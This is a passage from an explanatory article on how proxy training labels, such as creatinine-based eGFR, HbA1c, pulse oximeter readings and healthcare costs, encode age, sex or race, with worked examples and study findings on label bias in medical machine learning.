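# Proxy training labels that encode demographics instead of the target condition

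## What a proxy label is and how a model comes to learn the group

A proxy label is a quantity used to train a machine-learning model in place of the one its makers want to predict, which is often slow, costly or impossible to measure. For example, a hospital that wants to identify patients who need care may have only billing records. A proxy causes a particular kind of error when it also differs by age, sex, race or another trait among people whose condition is the same, because the model can then score well by learning to identify which group a person belongs to.

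Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained a neural network to estimate blood testosterone from photographs of the retina, using 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank. For men and women together, the network accounted for 54% of the variation in testosterone. Networks trained only on women accounted for 3%, and those trained only on men for 4%. The original network had mostly learned to tell men from women, which a network can do almost perfectly from a retinal photograph, and men have far more testosterone. That sex difference is real, so the blood test was not at fault, but the score would have been almost useless to a doctor trying to identify a man with unusually low testosterone.

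### Terms

The target condition is what a model's makers want it to predict or reward, such as kidney disease, need for care or a good answer. The proxy label is the measured quantity used in its place during training. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples: cost of care stands in for medical need, re-arrest for recidivism, and a supervisor's reviews for job performance. A group trait is a characteristic that sorts people into groups, such as age, sex, self-reported race, insurance status or dialect.

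Label bias is a systematic difference in the proxy label between people from different groups who have the same target condition. A laboratory test that errs at random, equally for everyone, is noisy but has no label bias. A disease that is twice as common in one group also produces no label bias if equally sick people get equal labels. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines label bias in terms of causal structure. When the target condition causes the proxy, the proxy is unbiased if it is statistically independent of the group given the condition. When the proxy comes before the condition, as blood pressure comes before a stroke, the proxy is unbiased if the condition is statistically independent of the group given the proxy.

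Some authors use "label bias" for any error in the recorded outcome. Guerdan and colleagues treat it as one kind of "target variable bias", which also includes outcomes that go unobserved because of an earlier decision, such as whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have defaulted. The concern is older than most of these terms. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) pointed out that health data contain errors in both inputs and outcomes, and that models trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing mistakes.

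Three measures of performance recur in this literature. R² is the share of the variation in a numerical outcome that the predictions account for. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the outcome's variance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to yes-or-no outcomes and is the probability that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it; 0.5 is chance. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk have the outcome.

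A model can have a good AUC and bad calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but make women at extremely high risk appear safe. All three measures compare predictions with a recorded outcome, so if that outcome is the proxy label, they measure only agreement with the proxy label.

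### The additive label model

The simplest description of a biased label adds a fixed amount for one group:

L = D + δA + ε

Here L is the label, D the target condition, and A the group, coded 0 or 1. The offset δ is the extra amount that people in group 1 receive at the same level of D, and ε is random error that averages zero for any inputs.

Training on a numerical label usually means minimising the mean squared error. Among all possible predictors from the inputs X, the one with the smallest such error is the average label among people who share those inputs, written E[L | X]. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of a variable that is 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. It follows that

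E[L | X] = E[D | X] + δ · P(A = 1 | X)

The term E[D | X] is the best available guess at the condition, which is what the makers wanted. The other term is the group offset multiplied by the probability, given the inputs, that the patient belongs to group 1. The derivation doesn't require A to be an input. If an X-ray makes it 95% likely that the patient belongs to group 1, the prediction includes 95% of the offset. If the inputs carry no information about the group, this term is the same for everyone and doesn't affect how patients are ranked. A feature that improves the prediction only through this term is a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the condition.

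Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) prove a version of this result in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* and test it on 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth, then raised the men's and lowered the women's by random amounts averaging b points, which added an average gap of 2b points between the sexes. They turned the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text), left gender out of the inputs, and trained a regression on the altered scores.

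Gender could still be predicted from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. To test how the regression used this information, the team made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. Switching versions moved the estimated probability that the applicant was male by 91 percentage points, so about nine-tenths of the offset should pass into the predictions. The measured gap grew with b almost exactly as predicted. At b = 2.5, a policy of admitting the top fifth by predicted score would have admitted almost no women. Even after the applications were rewritten in gender-neutral language, a classifier could recover gender with an AUC of 0.81. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but because the researchers added the offset themselves, it doesn't show how large such offsets are in real admissions.

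How much of the offset gets through depends on how readable the group is, and that varies a good deal. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the prediction for any label as a weighted sum over groups,

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

and call the weight p(a | x) "subgroup separability". They measured it by training classifiers to recognise the group in eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a trait. The AUC ran from 0.64, for sex in one set of retinal photographs, to 0.99, for sex in one set of chest X-rays; for race in chest X-rays it was about 0.94 to 0.95. Gerrits and colleagues read sex from retinal photographs at 0.97, so the figure evidently depends on the dataset and the classifier as well as the kind of image.

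Jones and Glocker then relabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group as negative, retrained the disease classifiers, and tested them on correct labels. Where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount, because the classifier had to apply much the same rule to both groups and the other group's correct labels largely offset the wrong ones. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy fell more, mainly for the mislabelled group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that, in models that trace the outlines of structures in images, separability similarly affects whether label bias appears as a gap between groups or as a general loss of performance. The absence of a gap is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct.

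### A worked example

Let D have mean 0 and variance 1 and be independent of the group. Half the people are in each group, δ is 2, and for simplicity there is no random error. The offset 2A is 0 for half the people and 2 for the other half, so its variance is 1 and the label's variance is 2.

Suppose that X reveals the group and nothing else. The best prediction is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 2 for everyone in group 1. The error left over is D itself, with variance 1, so R² on the label is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. In many fields that would count as a promising result. Inside each group, however, everyone gets the same prediction, and R² is 0. It is also 0 for the condition, because the predictions are independent of D and no rescaling can make them informative. (Without rescaling they do worse than a constant, with an R² of −2.)

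Real inputs usually contain some evidence of the condition too. Suppose a medical test accounts for half the variance of D, equally well in both groups, and carries no information about the group. The table compares three models, with R² computed after the best linear rescaling of the predictions.

| What the inputs reveal | R² on the label | R² on the condition | R² inside each group |
|---|---|---|---|
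| The group only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The test only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The group and the test | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Adding the group to the test triples R² on the label and cuts R² on the condition to a third. The model predicts as well as before within each group. The harm is in comparisons across groups, where a healthy person in group 1 can outscore a sick person in group 0. Any program that applies one cutoff to everybody makes such comparisons.

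AUC and calibration do not reveal the problem either. If D is normally distributed and the label counts as positive when L exceeds 1, about 84% of group 1 and 16% of group 0 are positive. The model that sees only the group assigns exactly those probabilities, so it is perfectly calibrated to the label, both overall and within each group. Its AUC is 0.84 for the label but 0.5 for any cutoff on the condition itself.

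### Real differences, label bias and under-representation

A model can treat groups differently even when its label is accurate, because the condition may be more common or more severe in one group. In the notation above, D itself is then higher in group 1 by some amount Δ, and a good estimate of D should reflect this difference, as a doctor's judgement reflects a patient's age. This is not a measurement error, but whether a given use of the group is acceptable is a separate question.

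A real difference and a label offset look alike in the training data. The average label differs between the groups by Δ + δ, and no amount of data on labels, inputs and groups alone can separate the two terms. Jones and Glocker make the general point that for any dataset one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well. In one of their examples, a disease is more prevalent in one racial group because of unequal access to healthcare. In another, software extracts disease labels from radiology reports, and the quality of the labels depends on the language of the report. The remedy in the first case is better care and perhaps a model that takes the difference into account, while in the second it is better labels. Telling the cases apart requires either outside knowledge of how the label arose or a reference measurement, which is a better but more expensive measure of the condition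 and is usually available for only a few people.

A model's dependence on a group trait is a reason to examine the label, but it does not establish label bias. In the admissions experiment, even before Islev and colleagues added any offset, their model scored the female version of an application 0.67 points higher on average than the male version. They suggest that the embeddings missed some facts about past performance that correlate with gender, so the model used gender in their place. Models with a broader set of inputs showed virtually no such gap.

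Under-representation is a shortage of examples from one group. Even if the labels are fair, the model can predict badly for that group because it has seen too few of its members to estimate E[L | X] well. The natural remedy is to collect more examples from that group. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared under-representation with label bias in eight pairings of a dataset with a group trait, always testing on unaltered data. Their main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which in a medical dataset is the share of sick people whom the model flags.

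In a large set of chest X-rays, removing every woman from the training data widened the gap between men and women from 0.01 to 0.06. Keeping the women but labelling a fifth of the sick ones as healthy widened it to 0.09, and labelling all the sick women as healthy widened it to 0.48. Removing the whole disadvantaged group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight pairings. Mislabelling did the most harm where the other inputs revealed the group, as expected from the additive model. In the two datasets where the group was hardest to infer from the other inputs, the gap did not change significantly even when every positive case in the disadvantaged group was labelled negative.

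Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasised under-representation. That holds for data like theirs, where a rule learned from one group apparently also worked for the other, but it may not hold where a disease looks different in different people.

### Why more data and higher accuracy do not help

More data would fix under-representation and average out the random error ε, but it would not remove the offset δ. As the training set grows, a flexible model comes closer to E[L | X], which includes δ. Ceccon and colleagues found that extra examples can be harmful if their labels are biased. In six of the eight pairings, when a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive cases were mislabelled, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it, although most of these differences were smaller than their spread across repeated runs.

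Adding more kinds of input is risky because each may make the group easier to recognise and push P(A = 1 | X) towards certainty. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) worked out when an extra input does net harm. They compare a fuller model with a simpler one that lacks one feature, both trained on the proxy. The simpler model has an equal or smaller squared error on the true outcome if the fuller model's predictions have zero or negative covariance with that outcome among people alike in the remaining inputs. The group in the worked example meets this condition because it has no relation to D among people with the same test result. If the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, the usual advice to include more information holds.

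Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is arrest as a proxy for offending. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood predicts arrests better but, if where people live has little effect on how they behave, predicts offending worse. No record of offending exists, so they had to simulate it, and the size of the effect depends on their assumptions.

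A held-out test set won't reveal the problem if its labels come from the same source, because the offset raises the score there too. The offset can also distort the choice of a decision threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density classification from mammograms, reports that setting the threshold on biased validation labels instead of clean ones changed the results for subgroups. In an example from Mhasawade and colleagues, adding race to a model that predicts health costs equalised Black and white patients' costs at the enrolment cutoff but widened the difference in their number of chronic conditions.

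## Tracing group information in laboratory values and device readings

To check a label, a reviewer first lists every step between the patient's body and the recorded number, and marks those where age, sex, race or another trait can change the result. A trait can affect a laboratory value or device reading through a term in a formula, through physiology unrelated to the disease, or through an instrument that responds differently to different bodies.

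### The formula: estimated kidney function

The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. To measure it, a clinic injects a substance such as iohexol and tracks how fast the kidneys clear it. Few patients have this test. Laboratories instead estimate GFR (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. The usual cut-off for kidney disease is an eGFR below 60 millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface.

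Researchers often train models on estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). An, Vaghefi and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of alternative eGFR definitions on the performance of deep learning models*, noted that every earlier group that had trained networks to diagnose kidney disease directly from retinal photographs used eGFR as the ground truth. The equations those groups used included age, gender and race as well as creatinine, so the labels themselves encoded demographic information.

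The current equation dates from 2021 and comes from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it as

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Scr is the creatinine level in mg/dL. The constant κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The first creatinine term applies below κ and the second, which is much steeper, applies above it, so only one of them differs from 1 for any given patient.

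For a man with a creatinine of 1.3, dividing by 0.9 gives 1.44, and raising that to the power −1.2 gives 0.643, so the part of the equation before the age term comes to about 91. At age 40 the age term is 0.78 and his eGFR is 71. At age 80 the age term is 0.61 and his eGFR is 56. A label with a cut-off at 60 would therefore class him as healthy at 40 and diseased at 80 on the same blood result. If his creatinine stayed at 1.3 throughout, the label would change to diseased when he turned 68.

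Sex changes the result by more than the factor of 1.012, because it also determines κ. A 40-year-old woman with the same creatinine of 1.3 has an eGFR of 53, a quarter lower than the man's.

These adjustments are partly correct. Kidney function falls with age, and older people also tend to have less muscle and produce less creatinine, so the same reading usually indicates weaker kidneys in an 80-year-old than in a 40-year-old. The collaboration fitted the age term to people whose filtration rate had been measured directly, and for a typical patient the term makes the label more accurate. But it applies the same reduction to every 80-year-old, including one who has kept both his muscle and his kidney function. A model that can infer age from an image can reproduce that part of the label without detecting anything about the kidneys.

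The right size for the adjustment is also uncertain. Fino, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Study variation in estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR) from serum creatinine*, examined 13,391 people with measured GFR in 26 studies and let the coefficients vary between studies. The yearly age factor ranged from 0.988 to 0.996. Over forty years, a factor in that range lowers estimated GFR by about 15% to 38% at equal creatinine, compared with 22% in the published equation. The factor for women ranged from 0.85 to 1.08. The relation between creatinine and GFR also differed between studies that recruited people with kidney disease and those that did not, so an equation's offset can differ between hospital patients and healthy volunteers.

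Fino and colleagues nevertheless defend the pooled equation, because equations fitted to a single study were much less accurate elsewhere. The pooled equation's estimates fall within 30% of measured GFR for 80–90% of patients. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the reference measurement, which varies by about 12% around the true value.

### The race multiplier and its removal

Until 2021, the standard equations also included race. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation multiplied the result by about 1.15 for Black patients, because Black participants in earlier studies had higher average creatinine than others with the same measured GFR. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3, the 2009 coefficients in *Combined Creatinine and Cystatin C Equations Improve Estimation of Glomerular Filtration Rate* give an eGFR of about 68 if he is Black and about 59 if he is not, which puts the two results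 on opposite sides of the cut-off. The 2021 equation gives 63 in both cases.

Supporters of the multiplier argued that it cancelled an offset in creatinine that would otherwise make Black patients' kidneys look worse, on average, than they were. Opponents replied that race is a social category, and that doctors can infer little about any one patient from a single average. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* cites evidence that the difference is more cultural than biological. The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier at any given creatinine level, which mattered wherever care depended on a cut-off. According to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), the calculation delayed Black patients' access to kidney transplants for years.

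In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months comparing the alternatives on criteria including accuracy against measured GFR, test availability and consequences for care. It recommended that all US laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately.

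The collaboration had re-estimated the other coefficients for that equation instead of only deleting the multiplier. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites a study in which deletion alone led to greater underestimation of GFR in Black adults. Re-estimation spreads the error across both groups. According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, the 2021 equation tends to give slightly high values for people who are not Black and low values for Black people. In Europe, the federation of clinical chemistry societies has kept the 2009 equation without its values for Black patients.

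Removing a trait from a formula does not necessarily remove it from the label. Creatinine still differs by race at equal measured GFR, and the race-free equation carries part of that difference into its estimates. The 2009 equation included a race term intended to cancel the difference. Determining which equation has less label bias requires comparing each with measured GFR in the population at hand.

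The change also altered who is counted as having chronic kidney disease. Among 246.6 million people in the United States, an estimated 26.9 million have the disease under the 2021 equation, compared with 29.6 million under the 2009 equation. A training set that spans the change may therefore contain labels based on both definitions, and a patient's label can change even if their kidneys don't. If the records include creatinine, age and sex, the dataset's makers can recompute every value with one equation.

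By late 2026 the removal of race from clinical tools was well advanced but incomplete. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a November brief from the US health policy organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. But McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reported in October that health systems had adopted the 2021 kidney function equation unevenly. In June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free eGFR for decisions about medication. Even recent eGFR values from different hospitals may therefore come from different formulas.

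### Physiology unrelated to the disease

Group information is easiest to find in formulas, because they are written down. A raw laboratory value can also carry group information if something other than the target condition raises or lowers it and is more common in one group.

Doctors diagnose and monitor type 2 diabetes largely with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that has sugar attached to it. Sugar builds up on haemoglobin throughout the life of a red blood cell, so the result depends on how long the cells live as well as on blood sugar. G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder, shortens their lives, which lowers HbA1c at the same blood sugar. The gene variants that cause it are most common in people with ancestors from Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Mediterranean, where they protected against severe malaria. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the deficiency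 is also more common in men.

Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, combined genetic data and health records for 467,368 UK Biobank participants and 43,011 British Bangladeshi and Pakistani volunteers in the Genes & Health study. About 1 in 7 Black men and 1 in 63 Asian men carried a deficiency variant, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 white men. Fewer than 1 in 50 male carriers had been diagnosed with the deficiency. Male carriers had an HbA1c on average 0.9 percentage points lower than other men, though their blood sugar differed negligibly. The usual threshold for diabetes is an HbA1c of 6.5%, so a carrier whose result would otherwise be 7.0% would have a result of about 6.1% and be classified as not having diabetes.

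To show how this affects a risk model, the team simulated two 40-year-old Black African men with the same body mass index, smoking habits, family history, medication and neighbourhood deprivation. QDiabetes, a risk calculator used in British general practice, put both men's risk of developing diabetes within ten years at 48.6% before any blood test. The team then assigned an HbA1c of 6.2% to the man without the variant and 5.6% to the carrier. These were the averages for non-carriers and carriers among Black men in UK Biobank who did not yet have diabetes but later developed it. Adding HbA1c raised the non-carrier's estimated risk to 71% but wrongly lowered the carrier's to 30%.

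Real patients showed a similar pattern. Male carriers with type 2 diabetes were on average 4.1 years older at diagnosis than other men with the disease (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.7). Their odds of complications in small blood vessels, mainly in the eyes, were 1.37 times as high. Among Black men alone, the difference in age at diagnosis was 7.4 years, but that estimate is based on nine carriers. Late diagnosis also affects training labels, because a dataset that relies on recorded diagnoses will label carriers as healthy during the delay.

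Comparing average HbA1c by race could easily miss this error. If 15% of Black men have results that are 0.9 points too low, the group average falls by only about 0.14 points. Martin and colleagues also note that HbA1c can overstate blood sugar in non-white people without the deficiency, which raises the average. The two errors could nearly cancel in the group average while about one in seven Black men still had a badly wrong label. Grouping by genotype is more useful here because race is only a crude substitute for it.

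Creatinine has a comparable weakness, because its level in the blood depends on how much muscle a person has as well as on how well the kidneys clear it. An and colleagues also list vigorous exercise, long-term steroid treatment and an overactive thyroid as influences. The age and sex terms in the eGFR equation adjust for average differences in muscle between groups, but not for differences among people of the same age and sex. If extra muscle raises a man's creatinine by 20% and his kidneys are unchanged, his eGFR under the 2021 equation falls by about 20%. For the 40-year-old in the earlier example, that is a drop from 71 to 57. Muscle loss lowers creatinine and raises eGFR, which can hide kidney disease in people who are frail or have been ill for a long time.

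Cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter from the blood, depends much less on muscle than creatinine does. Its age factor in the CKD-EPI cystatin equation is 0.9962 a year, which lowers the estimate by about 14% over forty years, compared with 22% in the creatinine equation. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* describes estimates based on cystatin C as independent of race or ancestry, though the test is relatively expensive and not widely available. According to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, the race-free equations that combine creatinine with cystatin C are more accurate and leave smaller differences between Black and non-Black people. An and colleagues used both the creatinine-only and the combined equation as training labels, so their study is a useful test of how much the choice matters. Labels based on cystatin C still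 encode age and sex, because its equation has terms for both.

A heart failure label based on NT-proBNP, a blood marker, can also reflect other conditions. NT-proBNP levels rise when heart muscle is under strain, and low levels help to rule out heart failure. But levels also rise with age, declining kidney function and some heart rhythm disturbances, so an older person with weak kidneys can have a higher value than a younger person whose heart is under the same strain.

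Palanchuk (2026), in *ECG for laboratory values*, trained a neural network to predict NT-proBNP from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and patient metadata. The network separated high from low values with an AUC of 0.876 using a standard twelve-lead recording and 0.849 using a single lead. Palanchuk notes that age, kidney function and rhythm all affect NT-proBNP, so an unknown part of that success may come from recognising older patients or irregular rhythms. Fixed thresholds make the problem worse. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses 400 and 2,000 pg/mL to decide how urgently a patient needs further assessment. These thresholds are reasonable for deciding who should have a heart scan, but as training labels they produce extra positives among older patients.

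As with kidney function, part of the association with age is real, because heart failure is more common in older people. Estimating the offset requires assessing the heart separately.

### The instrument: pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in arterial blood is carrying oxygen. Its reading is called SpO₂. The reference measurement, arterial oxygen saturation (SaO₂), requires a blood sample from an artery.

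Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, explain the method. The device shines red light at 660 nanometres and infrared light at 940 nanometres through the finger. Haemoglobin with and without oxygen absorbs the two colours in different proportions. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the pulsing part of the signal (AC) comes from arterial blood and the steady part (DC) comes mostly from skin, bone and veins. The oximeter computes a "ratio of ratios",

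R = (AC₆₆₀ / DC₆₆₀) / (AC₉₄₀ / DC₉₄₀)

and converts R to a saturation with a look-up table, which the manufacturer builds by comparing R with blood samples from volunteers.

Skin pigment can affect the reading even though dividing AC by DC cancels anything that dims one colour by a constant proportion. R also depends on how far each colour travels through the tissue, and the look-up table relies on the ratio of the two distances being the same in everyone. Melanin absorbs light, and darker skin also scatters it differently, which can change those distances. The same R can then correspond to different true saturations in people with light and dark skin. If most of the volunteers had light skin, the table will fit light-skinned people best.

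The largest body of evidence comes from hospital records in which an oximeter reading and an arterial sample were taken within a few minutes of each other. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, found 30,039 such pairs for patients outside intensive care in US Veterans hospitals between 2013 and 2019. They counted low oxygen as missed when the oximeter showed 92% or more but the true saturation was below 88%. Among readings of 92% or more, this happened in 19.6% of pairs from Black patients and 15.6% of pairs from white patients. The difference was 4.0 percentage points after adjusting for age, sex, illnesses and other factors, and 4.6 points when the analysis was restricted to pairs no more than two minutes apart.

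On average, the oximeters read 4.0 points too high in Black patients and 2.3 points too high in white patients. In the additive model, the shared error is 2.3 points and the offset δ is 1.7 points. This offset changes how many people fall on the wrong side of a cut-off, even though it is small compared with the random error, which had a standard deviation of about 7 points in both groups.

Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, used five databases, mostly from intensive care, and took the first suitable pair of readings from each of 87,971 hospital encounters. They defined a miss more broadly, as any oximeter reading of 88% or more when the true value was below 88%. The miss rate was 6.8% for Black patients, 6.0% for Hispanic patients, 4.8% for Asian patients and 4.9% for white patients. The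 risk of missed low oxygen reached 5% at an oximeter reading of 94% for white patients, 95% for Asian patients and 97% for Black and Hispanic patients, so a single alarm threshold implies different risks across groups.

A similar gap appears in children. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2022) compared 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 patients at one hospital in Michigan. By Valbuena and colleagues' definition, the oximeter missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. When the oximeter showed between 92% and 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 29% of readings from Black children and 13% of those from white children.

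The direction is the same in all three studies, but the exact rates should not be applied to other patients, because doctors draw arterial blood when they are worried, so people with paired readings are sicker than most. Doctors also draw it more often for some groups than others. In the data from Wong and colleagues, 5.6% of encounters with white patients included an arterial sample, compared with 2.8% for Black patients and 1.9% for Hispanic patients. The reference measurement is scarcest for some of the groups in which the oximeter is least reliable. Recorded race is also only a rough guide to skin colour, and other causes, such as poor circulation in the finger, may explain part of the difference.

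### Severity scores and the state of regulation

An oximeter reading often reaches a model as part of a composite score. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) adds up points for failing organs. Its respiratory part relies on oxygen pressure in arterial blood, but without an arterial sample, researchers often substitute the oximeter reading or count the lungs as normal. Early-warning scores use the oximeter directly. Britain's NEWS2 normally gives 2 points for a saturation of 92–93% and none for 96% or more, so a patient at 93% whose oximeter shows 96% gets 0 points instead of 2. If a model's label is a high score, or a rise in the score, patients with darker skin will need to be sicker to get a positive label.

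Wong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that scores can miss this illness. At the first blood sample, Black patients with missed low oxygen had a slightly lower average SOFA score than other Black patients, 4.98 against 5.26. A day later their average was higher, 8.17 against 7.26, and about 21% of them died in hospital, compared with 15% of the others. SOFA scores were missing for more than half of the encounters, and the study can't show that missing the low oxygen caused the deaths. Still, a label based on the first score would have recorded these patients as slightly less ill, on average, than the other Black patients.

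Better instruments would reduce the problem at its source, but US rules do not yet require them. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends clinical testing and labelling that account for skin pigmentation. Undark (2025) reported that manufacturers of existing devices could submit performance data for a review that the agency aims to finish within 30 days. The FDA also proposed to publish a list of the devices it had reviewed. The draft is non-binding and would replace 2013 guidance that few companies appear to have followed. Sleep Review describes a study of FDA clearance summaries that found terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour in only 25% of those since 2016.

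The guidance was still unfinished in October 2026. The FDA placed its completion among the second-tier priorities for fiscal year 2027, which it will publish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even if the final version came out promptly, the old readings would stay in hospital databases, and models train on those readings.

### Offsets and better measurements

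The direction of each offset below is for people with the same target condition.

| Label | Route | Direction of the offset | Better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR from creatinine, 2021 equation | Formula and physiology | Too low for muscular people; tends to be low for Black people and slightly high for others | Measured GFR, or an equation with both creatinine and cystatin C |
| HbA1c | Physiology | Too low for people with G6PD deficiency | Fasting blood glucose |
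| NT-proBNP | Physiology | Higher in older people and those with weak kidneys | Heart ultrasound with a clinical assessment |
| Oximeter reading (SpO₂) | Instrument | Too high, on average, for people with darker skin | Arterial oxygen saturation (SaO₂) |
| Severity score that uses SpO₂ | Instrument, through a formula | Too low for people with darker skin | The same score with arterial values |

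## Tracing group information in costs, billing codes and diagnoses

Costs, billing codes and diagnoses record what the health system did for a patient and don't directly measure the patient's health. A sick person appears in these records only after seeking care, reaching a clinic and seeing a doctor who orders the right test or treatment. Insurance, distance, trust and doctors' habits affect these steps and differ between groups, so equally sick people from different groups can have very different records.

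### Cost as a label for need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Most are proprietary, and outside researchers can rarely examine them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, could study one widely used algorithm because a large academic hospital gave them the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later outcomes.

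A programme should ideally enrol the patients it would help most, but benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The algorithm's manufacturer measured need by a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost summarises health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The choice was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them on how well they predicted cost.

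The inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, all taken from the previous year's insurance claims. The manufacturer left race out. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a calibration check against that label would have found little wrong. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

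Black patients, however, were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and clinic measurements also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements are important corroboration because the count of conditions comes from diagnosis codes, which are also incomplete. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count understates the difference.

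The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally sick. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients, even with insurance, may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. They also suggest that discrimination and mistrust may contribute. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

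Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. In the additive model, the real difference Δ and the offset δ had opposite signs, and Δ was larger in magnitude, so comparing average costs would have given the wrong sign for δ.

A label can also be right on average for a whole population but wrong for every group in it, as the economist David Autor points out in MIT lecture slides titled *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025). About 12% of the hospital's data came from Black patients. If costs are compared with average spending at each level of illness, a gap of $1,801 makes Black patients' costs about $1,590 too low and white patients' costs about $210 too high. Race was not an input, but the previous year's costs and procedures probably carried much of this error into the model, because people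 who receive too little care one year often receive too little the next.

### What happened when the label changed

To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used patients' actual recorded health, which a real algorithm would have to predict, so the 46.5% figure measures the disparity but doesn't forecast what a better label would achieve.

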